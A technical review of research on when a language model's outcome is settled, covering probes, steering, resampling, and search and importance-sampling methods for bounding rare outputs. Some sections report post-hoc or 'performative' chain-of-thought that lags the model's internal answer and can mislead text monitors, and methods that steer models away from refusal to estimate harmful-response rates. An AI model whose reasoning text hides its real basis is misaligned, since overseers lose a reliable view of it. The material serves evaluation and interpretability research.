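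Bogdan and colleagues compared their resampling results with measurements of attention. Some attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences, often plans and expressions of doubt. The attention a sentence received from these heads had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling. When the researchers blocked attention to a sentence and measured the change in later logits, the correlation with resampling was 0.20. They consider this substantial, given that the methods measure different things and resampling is noisy. It is some evidence of a relationship, but the relationship is far too weak to infer what a particular head does from a sentence's importance.

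When the software moves hinted reasoning to an unhinted prompt, the model recomputes every activation from the words alone, so the transplant loses anything the hint had added to the activations without changing the words. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied such effects by holding the response fixed while adding or removing a suggestion in the prompt. The prompts contained stories about moral conflicts, and the suggestion was that the story's author was in the wrong. Gemma, a Google model, clearly mentioned the suggestion in as few as 4 of 500 responses, although the suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6%.

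Im and colleagues trained a small module to edit the activations in one layer so that the next-token probabilities matched those under the other prompt. The most influential edits were often at words in the question and at spaces, line breaks or punctuation in the response. Someone analyzing the response sentence by sentence would have no reason to examine a line break separately. The module is only an approximation, recovering 47.8% of the difference in probabilities in a DeepSeek model, so they also patched activations in the original model. This confirmed that the question and filler tokens carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. In some cases, the patches changed the final answer.

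## Whether activations hold the outcome before the words are drawn

Im and colleagues found that activations at line breaks can carry influences that a reader of the text would miss. A probe might therefore predict how a text will turn out before the model writes it, using far less compute than resampling. Researchers have now tried this with rhymes, decisions to use a tool, and answers to questions. To interpret their results, we need to know how well any probe could do when random draws shape the rest of the text.

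### The most a probe can predict

The prefix and the weights determine the activations, and the sampler's later random numbers depend on neither, so no probe can foresee the later draws. Before the first token of the review, the activations are the same in every run. A probe can do no better than always predict a positive review, which is right 59% of the time. After the first token, it can predict a positive review after "The" and a negative one after "Sadly", which is right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 83% of the time. With V(t) again standing for the chance of a positive review after t tokens,

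highest possible accuracy = average of the larger of V(t) and 1 − V(t)

This limit on accuracy never falls as the text grows, because a prediction from the longer prefix can always ignore the extra tokens. So if a probe becomes less accurate partway through a set of texts, the information has become harder to read from the activation it uses, even though the outcomes are no less certain overall.

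A successful probe also gives an upper limit on how much chance affects the outcome. If the probe predicts 95% of outcomes correctly on new texts, the best possible predictor is right at least that often, so the later draws lead to the less likely outcome in at most 5% of texts. However, a probe can fail even when chance has no effect. A model that always works out 17 × 23 correctly will end with 391 whatever the sampler draws, but its activations may not contain 391 before it does the calculation.

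Activations can also represent the odds without representing a choice. A probe that gave a 59% chance of a positive review before the first word would have the odds exactly right, even though 41% of the reviews would turn out negative. We could say that the model had already chosen only if we knew that one outcome was nearly certain and that the activation helped cause it.

### Reading the odds

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activations contain the odds of each final answer. The researchers used Forking Paths Analysis to estimate the distribution of final answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, at each token of a written solution. They then trained a linear probe to predict this distribution from the activation at the same token. The loss was the KL divergence between the two distributions, and it can reach zero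 even when the answer is uncertain.

For comparison, they trained a second probe to predict Llama's answers from the activations of Gemma 2 2B as it processed the same text. Only Llama's activations can hold information specific to how Llama will continue. Over ten algebra problems, the loss at layer 8 was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 1.53 for predicting equal chances for every answer. Most of what the probes could predict was therefore available from the text, and Llama's own activations added a little more.

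The test tokens came from the same ten texts as the training tokens, which makes the task much easier. Neighbouring tokens usually have almost the same outcome distribution, so a probe can do well by recognizing the passage and repeating the distribution it learned there. Gemma's probe could do this too, but Llama's activations may mark the position in the text more clearly. Testing the probes on new problems would show whether they had learned anything general about the odds of each outcome.

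The group also tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer from each token. They made a steering vector by taking the mean activations over 500 solutions that reached the answer and subtracting the mean over 500 that didn't. They then sampled ten continuations from each token, adding the vector throughout, and subtracted the answer's unsteered probability from the share of these continuations that gave the answer.

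In one problem, selling a book for 27.50 brings a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit. When the word "loss" appeared in the solution, the probability of the right answer fell sharply, and steering towards it almost stopped working. Across the tokens of this solution, the correlation between the right answer's unsteered probability and the steering effect was 0.57 on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four problems was 0.64.

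Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best when the model is least certain. But the same pattern would appear if steering changed the odds equally at every token. If a vector always multiplied the odds of a positive review by four, it would raise a probability of 0.59 to 0.85 and one of 0.10 to 0.31, but one of 0.01 only to 0.04. The gain shrinks near zero because there is little probability to multiply, so the correlation doesn't show that the model becomes harder to steer once the outcome is settled.

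The steering evidence is also thin. The group chose the four problems because the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten samples. Ten continuations per token are too few to measure small steering effects well, and the logarithmic scale gives these effects a lot of weight.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) offer other evidence in *U-Space* that models represent uncertainty. They built directions in activation space from words for doubt and certainty, and steering models along these directions could make them hesitate even on simple questions. The directions can indicate how uncertain a model is, but not which outcomes are still possible.

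### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence that a model can represent a word before writing it comes from rhyming couplets. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could improvise a rhyming line, choosing the rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan the rhyme first and write the line to lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if a representation of the later word is active earlier in the text and influences the tokens leading up to that word.

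Lindsey and colleagues found that representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. They then suppressed the planned word's features and injected those of an alternative. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a later test of how far the result generalizes, reports that the line changed only when Lindsey and colleagues intervened at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme.

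This evidence is causal, and it shows where the plan has its effect. It also partly answers Zur's question about whether a mechanism becomes active again at every token. Here, the later words seem to depend on information stored once, at the line break. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

Chance can still affect the ending after the model has formed a plan. With "rabbit" and "habit" both active, the plan narrows the possible endings but doesn't fix one. The words sampled early in the second line could then determine the ending, because only "rabbit" fits after "a starving".

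The evidence from open models is mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied the Qwen3 family. Ameisen also worked on the Anthropic study. They found little planning in couplets, although larger models planned more successfully in the other tasks. The larger models still rhymed their couplets more than half the time, and those with 8 billion parameters matched at least the vowel sound in over 70% of them. A rhyme alone is therefore weak evidence that the model planned it.

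*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from linear probes, using 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the larger open models, probes predicted the second rhyme much better from the end of the first line or the line break than from later tokens. The text up to a later token contains at least as much information about the rhyme, so the fall in accuracy means the information is concentrated at the earlier positions.

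These probes are only predictive, though. Few common words rhyme with "grab it", so a probe that detects the first line's ending can often predict the second's, even if the model doesn't use that prediction. The findings could also differ because of the size of the models or the quality of the tools. *Planning or Improvisation?* describes its open models as two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the tools that break their activations into features as 10 to 2,000 times narrower. Failing to find a plan with such tools doesn't prove that there was none.

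### Answers before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a probe to look for the answer in a model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The probe used the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token of the prompt.

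They measured the probe's success by AUC, the chance that it scores a random "yes" response higher than a random "no" response. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For each model and task, they also took 50 correct responses and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or changed it to imply the wrong answer. The table gives ranges across the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Answer changed without reasoning | Answer changed by wrong reasoning |
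|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The responses were sampled at temperature 0.7, so an AUC near 1 on the first two tasks means that the question alone must have determined nearly all the answers and luck had little effect. The lower AUC for logic doesn't show that luck mattered more there. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept all 50 of its correct logic answers without the reasoning, although its probe had an AUC of only 0.69. The model could apparently reach these answers without writing out the steps, but the probe couldn't reliably detect them at the colon.

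The anachronism results also show why "committed" can be too strong a word. The probe was almost perfect, yet wrong reasoning written by GPT-5 changed more than half of the correct answers in every model. The tested models might rarely have made such errors themselves. An answer can be nearly certain in ordinary sampling and still depend on text that the model almost never writes.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding it to the activations at every generated token. This flipped answers more often than adding random directions of the same size, especially in the larger models. One steered model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer about a sports statement. Another correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, but then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

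The group argues from such cases that the direction carries information about the answer and that steering doesn't merely damage the model's reasoning. But damage probably explains some of the flips. In a random sample of 200 wrong answers after steering, a judge model labeled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

Cox and colleagues point out that the steering also covered the tokens where the model stated its answer. It may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no" without changing any earlier choice. The experiment provides causal evidence about the direction, but not about the activation at the colon, where the researchers found that direction.

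The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The probe's AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it was above 0.9. Steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text, but add that their steering method may not suit such models.

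### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did find early signals in reasoning models for a different kind of outcome, whether the model calls a tool, such as a weather service, or responds without one. Linear probes predicted this decision from activations at the end of the prompt, with an AUC above 0.9 for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks.

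The prompts, however, contain strong hints about the decision. Some list no tools, and others list only tools that don't match the request. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting whether a suitable tool is available, which helps determine the decision, rather than by detecting the decision itself. The restaurant-review probe has a similar problem, since it may have detected only the earlier reviewer's opinion.

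The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 100% by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty. Uncertainty can rise in individual traces, but the highest possible accuracy can't fall on average, so the dip must come from where or how the activations store the information. A probe that combines several tokens might not show the dip.

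The group also steered the models with the average difference between activations before tool calls and activations before other responses. The table shows how often steering at the highest strength tested reversed the decision, with 100 examples in each direction.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, When2Call, with thinking | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3, When2Call, without thinking | 18% | 29% |
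| Qwen3, BFCL, with thinking | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3, BFCL, without thinking | 20% | 27% |
| GLM, When2Call, with thinking | 11% | 21% |
| GLM, BFCL, with thinking | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task never reversed a decision, which is good evidence that the tool-call direction has a specific effect. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool could change the volume. Qwen3 originally explained that it couldn't play the song, but when steered along the tool-call direction, it set the volume to 100.

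As in the experiments by Cox and colleagues, the steering continued while the model wrote. Steering flipped Qwen3's decisions more often with thinking than without it, which suggests that some of the effect came through the reasoning, where the vector had many more tokens to act on. If thinking only justified a decision made beforehand, we would expect it to make little difference to the flip rate.

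Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives a small example in which activations show the odds of an answer but not which answer the model will eventually give. Qwen3-8B had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so driving is the only sensible answer, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses.

Jo read the activations just before the recommendation using a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The model reported "walk" for 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% of decisive readings on unrelated text. It also reported "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving.

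Reading "walk" from the activations in those responses would make sense if the activations reflected the usual answer and later text led away from it. But the evidence comes from one question with very few correct responses, and the readings depended heavily on wording. When the activations included the recommendation, an open question about the answer recovered "walk" in 2 of 16 cases, while asking "walk or drive?" recovered it in 11.

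### Following the answer through the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) tracked answers in two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways to predict the final answer from part of a trace. The first was an attention probe, which combines activations from all the tokens so far. The second was to interrupt the model and force it to answer. The third was to have a separate language model, the monitor, read the text and name an answer only if the reasoning had indicated one. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, probably because the answer isn't stored at a consistent place in a long trace.

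On MMLU-Redux, which tests general knowledge, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor was. On GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, where zero means they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

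They call reasoning "performative" if the model continues to deliberate in its text after its activations indicate a confident answer. In one trace about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability over 90% from the start, but the text went through all four options three times. In another, about Python, the probe's most probable answer changed at roughly the point where a difference between versions 2 and 3 appeared in the text.

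The comparison with the monitor exaggerates how much the text conceals, because the monitor was not supposed to use its own knowledge, while the probe could use the model's knowledge of the right option. On an easy question, the gap between the monitor and the probe may mean only that the model can recall the answer before explaining it. The researchers also didn't change any activations, so their results don't show that the early signal causes the final answer.

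The probe's confidence was well calibrated, so about 70% of the answers it rated 70% likely to be right were right. This doesn't show how much chance affects the answer to any one question. As with the "coin" and "divided" review models, each answer could have a 70% chance of being right when sampled, or 70% of the answers could already be certain to be right and the rest certain to be wrong. Resampling each trace from the point of the prediction would distinguish the two.

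### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which a reasoning model settles on its answer. They stopped each reasoning trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and measured its confidence in that answer. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

Every trace has a largest rise, so finding one doesn't prove that the answer formed suddenly. The size of the rise is better evidence. For GPT-OSS 20B on competition-style maths problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the size of the second-largest. On average, the boundary fell closer to the middle of the trace than to the end.

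The traces also contained confident intermediate guesses that the model later abandoned. For GPT-OSS 20B on the same maths problems, the sets of guesses in independently sampled traces had a median overlap of 0.71. The problem therefore influenced which wrong answers the model considered, even though the sampled text differed each time.

To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to harder competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the trace, 61% of the final answers stayed the same. When they left the text before the boundary intact and changed 20% of the numbers after it, 95% stayed the same.

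This comparison favours the boundary, because in the second case the model still had a complete, unaltered solution to answer from. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer, but this result shows that it can affect the answer if it contains enough errors.

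The boundary also shows when the model can state its answer, which may differ from when the outcome becomes nearly certain. In the base-16 example from Bogdan and colleagues, deciding to convert the number made the right answer much more likely before the model could give that answer when interrupted, so the outcome may be largely settled before the boundary. The outcome may also remain open after the boundary, because a greedy forced answer doesn't show how often sampled continuations would reach a different answer.

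### Where the results conflict

Boppana and colleagues found that early answers depend on the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family matters more. In Scalena and colleagues' experiments, Google's Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and GPT-OSS 20B reached it after 43–68%.

The choice of questions explains part of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues removed traces in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and they didn't include an easy recall test like MMLU-Redux. This left out many of the cases in which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers. Boppana and colleagues' results also differed between models. On GPQA-Diamond, their measure was 0.227 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1, although the two models had similar values on MMLU-Redux.

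Even within one model, GPT-OSS 20B, how well the outcome can be predicted before the reasoning depends on the task. Cox and colleagues could read its answers accurately at that point only on anachronisms, but Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict its tool-call decisions. This makes sense if whether a tool fits is mostly clear from the prompt, whereas a logic puzzle takes several steps. Esakkiraja and colleagues didn't steer this model because its architecture is different, so they showed only that the early signal predicts its tool-call decisions, not whether it influences them.

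Among these interventions, only the one on rhymes shows that an activation at a specific point before the relevant words affects the outcome. The experiments on answers and tool calls could test this more directly by steering only at the last token of the prompt.

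## Searching the space of possible continuations

A probe can at best recover the probability of an outcome, not the texts that lead to it. A hundred samples may not show those texts either if the outcome is rare. Zur suggested complementing the study of activations with a search over possible samples. Such a search can look for probable texts with the opposite outcome, find outcomes that ordinary sampling misses, and put limits on an outcome's probability.

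A search could find texts with the opposite outcome that would make better contrasts than the ones GCM used. GCM took its verse responses from a second prompt, but a search could find verse that the model would write, even if only rarely, after the prose prompt.

### The cost of plain sampling

Suppose an outcome occurs in one text out of 10,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − 0.9999^n, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 samples. Measuring its rate takes far more samples, because the relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of occurrences. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires 100 occurrences, or about a million samples.

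Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a large share of prompts can produce rare outcomes. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0%. Some of these may be mistakes by the model that judged the responses, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests even if every response were harmless.

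A set of samples with no hits still gives an upper limit on the hit rate. After 10,000 samples without a hit, the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for counts, runs from zero to about 5 in 10,000. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) observed no harmful responses to a test prompt at temperature 0.7. At temperature 1.0 they observed four, and the limits rose sharply each time one appeared.

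### Expanding the tree

All the continuations of a prompt form a tree, in which each branch adds a token and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its path. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, explore this tree without drawing any random numbers:

1. Start with the empty continuation, which has probability 1.
2. Pick the unresolved text with the highest probability.
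3. If it is unfinished, run the network once and add a branch for each possible next token. If it is finished, label it.
4. Update the bounds and repeat until every unresolved text has a probability below a chosen tolerance or the budget runs out.

The bounds come from the finished texts:

- lower bound = total probability of texts labelled positive
- upper bound = 1 − total probability of texts labelled negative

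If the labelled texts hold 0.90 of the probability and 0.55 is positive, then 0.35 is negative and the true positive rate lies between 0.55 and 0.65. The gap is the unresolved 0.10, which could go either way. For the two-token reviews, the search runs as follows:

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the start into "The" (0.70) and "Sadly" (0.30) | 0 | 1 |
| Expand "The" into "The good" (0.56) and "The bad" (0.14) | 0 | 1 |
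| Label "The good" | 0.56 | 1 |
| Expand "Sadly" into "Sadly bad" (0.27) and "Sadly good" (0.03) | 0.56 | 1 |
| Label "Sadly bad" | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Label "The bad" | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Label "Sadly good" | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no order of expanding prefixes reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the network than taking the most probable first. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so this order expands only prefixes above the tolerance, and any other method would have to expand those too.

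To save memory, the software drops the least likely branches but adds their probability to the upper bound, which keeps the bounds valid. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) also builds a tree of the most likely continuations, but discards the rest and estimates the harmful share only for the part it explored. In the example where the explored texts hold 0.90 of the probability, that share would be exact for those texts but would not cover the remaining 0.10.

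### How tight are the bounds?

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and continuing toxic text. They used 300 prompts per task and compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. The table gives the average bounds on the probability of a non-toxic continuation.

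| Model | BEAVER | Sampling verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68–0.91 | 0.65–1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.57–0.79 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.03–0.32 | 0.02–0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00–0.39 | 0.00–0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.02–0.24 | 0.01–0.97 |

A prompt counted as risky if the bounds proved that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline did, and it needed 4.4 times fewer runs of the network. On insecure code, it identified only 1.2 times as many.

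The baseline is a weak comparison because it ignores how often each response came up. The budget of 2,500 runs allows 78 responses of 32 tokens, and counting the toxic ones would give a 95% confidence interval at most about 0.23 wide. That is about as narrow as BEAVER's average bounds on this task, which are 0.22 to 0.39 wide. However, given the labels, BEAVER's bounds are certain rather than 95% reliable, and BEAVER usually needed far fewer than 2,500 runs.

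Length is a more serious obstacle to studying reviews. The responses in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens. Even if every token in a review had a probability of 0.9, the review's probability would fall below BEAVER's tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens, and the search would stop with almost everything unresolved. The search can close a branch early if later text can't change the outcome, as when a response has already leaked an address, but a review that opens with "Sadly" can still turn out positive.

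One way around the length limit is to sample the long part of a text and enumerate only its short ending. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with two reasoning models. They sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts and bounded the probability of an insecure answer after each chain. Even among the chains that drafted secure code, 22% of one model's and 49% of the other's left more than a 10% chance of an insecure answer.

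### Why beam search gives a biased picture

Beam search also favours probable texts. It extends a fixed number of prefixes by one token, keeps the most probable results and repeats. Unlike BEAVER, it doesn't track how much probability it has discarded.

Suppose a model writes one stock positive review 40% of the time and otherwise writes one of 1,000 negative reviews, each with a probability of 0.0006. A search for the ten most probable reviews will return the positive one and nine negative ones. Counting them suggests a positive rate of 10%, and weighting them by probability suggests 99%. Both estimates are far from 40% because the search gives no information about the other 991 negative reviews. The ten reviews do give valid bounds on the positive rate, but the range is wide, from 40% to about 99.5%.

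### Importance sampling

For rare outcomes in longer texts, a researcher can sample from a different model that produces the outcome more often and then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling, and the second model is the proposal. The estimate from k texts is

estimate = (1/k) × Σ label(text) × P(text | original) / P(text | proposal)

where the label is 1 if the text has the outcome and 0 if not. The ratio is the text's weight. It is below 1 for texts that the proposal writes too often.

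We can estimate the original model's rate of negative reviews using the opening edit as the proposal. The edit raises the probability of opening with "Sadly" from 0.3 to 0.6, so reviews that open with "Sadly" get a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and those that open with "The" get 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. Under the proposal, 54% of reviews are negative and open with "Sadly", and 8% are negative and open with "The". The weighted average is 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 1.75 = 0.41, which equals the original model's rate.

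Angell and colleagues create their proposal distribution by steering the original model's activations away from refusal. They report that their method matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But their brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples. At that probability, 10,000 samples would contain one hit on average, and none 37% of the time. The comparison can therefore show that the method works across many requests, but it can't confirm an estimate that small for a single request.

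Estimates like these have uses beyond a single prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest probabilities among its test queries to forecast risks over far more queries than it tests.

### How the weights fail

The estimate is right on average for any proposal that can produce every relevant text, but a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose a rare outcome has two forms, each with a probability of 0.00005. The proposal writes the first form half the time and the second once in a million texts. Nearly every run of 1,000 samples will contain only the first form and give an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true value. The weights will all look alike, so you can't detect the problem from the data. If the second form appears once, its weight of 50 will make the estimate about 500 times too high.

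*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this as under-coverage and recommends a proposal that makes the outcome more frequent while roughly preserving the relative frequencies of its different forms. A proposal that produces the outcome very often but doesn't preserve those relative frequencies may do worse.

The weights are less stable for long texts because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 tokens multiplies to about 130. To limit this, Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model's probabilities into the proposal, and they can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, after which every ratio is 1. With an equal mixture, no ratio can exceed 2, so switching back after ten tokens keeps every weight below about 1,000.

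### Transluce's propensity bound

The research lab Transluce uses a proposal to obtain a lower bound instead of an estimate. According to its description on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the propensity bound (PRBO) is a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a given behaviour in open models, including Llama and Qwen. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher explains that such an agent gets very little reward to learn from when the behaviour is rare, and that samples from a separate proposal model provide a smoother reward.

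The usual route from a proposal to a lower bound uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If every text from the proposal has the outcome, then

log P(outcome) ≥ average over proposal texts of log [ P(text | original) / P(text | proposal) ]

For negative reviews, a proposal that always writes "Sadly bad" gives a bound of 0.27. One that writes "Sadly bad" and "The bad" equally often gives 0.39, and one that writes them in the original model's proportions gives the exact rate, 0.41. A low bound can therefore mean that the behaviour is rare or that the proposal covers it poorly.

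### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling corrects a text only after the model has finished it. Sequential Monte Carlo corrects many partial texts as they grow. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, adapted a version for language models in which a learned "twist" function scores how promising each prefix is:

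1. Start K copies of the prompt and add one sampled token to each.
2. Weight each partial text by its twist score divided by its score before the new token. If the tokens came from a proposal, also multiply by the ratio of the original model's probability to the proposal's.
3. Draw K partial texts from this set in proportion to their weights. The search copies promising prefixes and drops poor ones.
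4. Repeat. At the last token, use the label of the finished text in place of its twist score.

The ideal twist score is the chance that the text will end with the desired outcome. Resampling from each token estimates this chance. For negative reviews, the ideal scores are 0.9 after "Sadly" and 0.2 after "The". The original model opens with "Sadly" 30% of the time. The weighted draw raises this to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%, exactly the share of negative reviews that open with it. If the starting score is 1, the average weight at this step is 0.41. Multiplying the average weights from all the steps estimates the outcome's probability.

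Nobody knows the ideal scores in advance, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate them. Poor scores don't bias the probability estimate, but they make individual runs unreliable. For example, if the network scores "The" too low, a run could discard every polite opening at the first step, and with them the third of negative reviews that start that way.

The group first tested the method on a small story-writing model, looking for stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Ordinary sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. When the twist also guided the choice of each next token, the method estimated the probability accurately with a K orders of magnitude smaller. Copying and dropping prefixes then brought no further benefit, so most of the improvement came from the learned score.

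### Pairing search with an activation intervention

Nazeri et al. and Angell et al. both combine search with changes to activations to find harmful texts. Nazeri et al. compute a direction from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless responses and use it to choose which branches of the tree to explore. They then add up the probabilities that the original, unsteered model assigns to the harmful texts they find, which gives a lower bound on its probability of producing a harmful text. A poor direction wastes computation but doesn't invalidate the bound. Neither method shows which part of the network makes those texts likely in the unsteered model.

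Zur's suggestion would require using search to attribute the probability of an outcome to components of a network. No published study appears to have done this, but existing methods offer several ways to try it.

A researcher could bound the positive rate with and without a patch. If the bounds are 0.55–0.65 for the original model and 0.35–0.45 for the patched one, the patch must have lowered the rate by 0.10 to 0.30, and this range has no sampling error. The method would work only for short texts.

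For longer ones, importance sampling can reuse a single set of texts for every patch, with the original model as the proposal:

positive rate after patch = average over original texts of [ label × P(text | patched) / P(text | original) ]

Under the opening edit, "The good" gets a weight of 0.4/0.7 and "Sadly good" gets a weight of 2, which gives 0.56 × 0.57 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.38, the same result as before. Testing GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 100 reviews would still take 14,400 runs, but each run would score a finished review in one pass instead of generating a new one token by token. When a patch has a small effect, much of the sampling error also cancels, as it does with shared random draws. The method fails if the patched model can produce text that the original never would. As a partial check, the weights should average 1 over all the texts. If a patch moves 5% of the reviews to an opening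 the original never produces, the weights will average 0.95.

Activations could also guide the search. Zur, Geiger and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the odds of each answer from a model's activations. An ideal twist predicts the same quantity, so a similar probe could supply the twist scores. Errors in the probe would make the search less efficient but would not bias the estimate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probability of a rare output from activations, without finding an example of it. One of their methods splits the final activation from each of n runs into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them into n² artificial activations. It then counts how many would produce the target token. In transformers with one to four layers, this method did better than plain sampling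 but generally worse than importance sampling. The randomness in their experiments came from the input, and the model always chose its most likely next token, so the result may not apply to sampled text.

### Are the texts that a search finds typical?

A text found by search proves that the model can produce the outcome, but the model may usually produce it in a different way. If steering leads to negative reviews that all begin with an insult, patching them will reveal the components that respond to insults, while the negative reviews that the model writes without steering might depend on other components.

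Zhao and colleagues measured how closely different methods reproduce the range of texts that have a given outcome. In one test, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this", and the target was the distribution of its one-star reviews. The KL divergence from the target to a method's texts, which is large when the method misses common types of review, was 0.47 for the twist-guided sampler and 0.87 for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains the model to write texts with a high score. On toxic stories, PPO had a slightly lower divergence than the twist-guided sampler when measured from the texts to the target (0.98 against 1.11), but a higher one from the target to the texts (1.32 against 1.07). This suggests that PPO found plausible toxic stories but missed more of their variety. *PosteriorBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for the same task of sampling texts given that they show a behaviour.

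Labelling errors also matter more when the outcome is rare. If one text in 10,000 has the outcome and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, 91% of the texts flagged under plain sampling are mistakes. A search guided by the classifier's score may find more of these mistakes, because it steers towards whatever the classifier accepts. Researchers can have people or a second classifier check the labels before patching.

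Any particular 100-token review is extremely improbable, so a low probability alone is not a reason to discard a text. It is fairer to compare the text's log-probability with those of ordinary samples of the same length and outcome. When the outcome is too rare to sample, there are no such samples, and the weights are the main guide to which texts found by the search are typical. A large weight means that the proposal generates that text too rarely, and the text may represent a common form of the outcome that the search has mostly missed.
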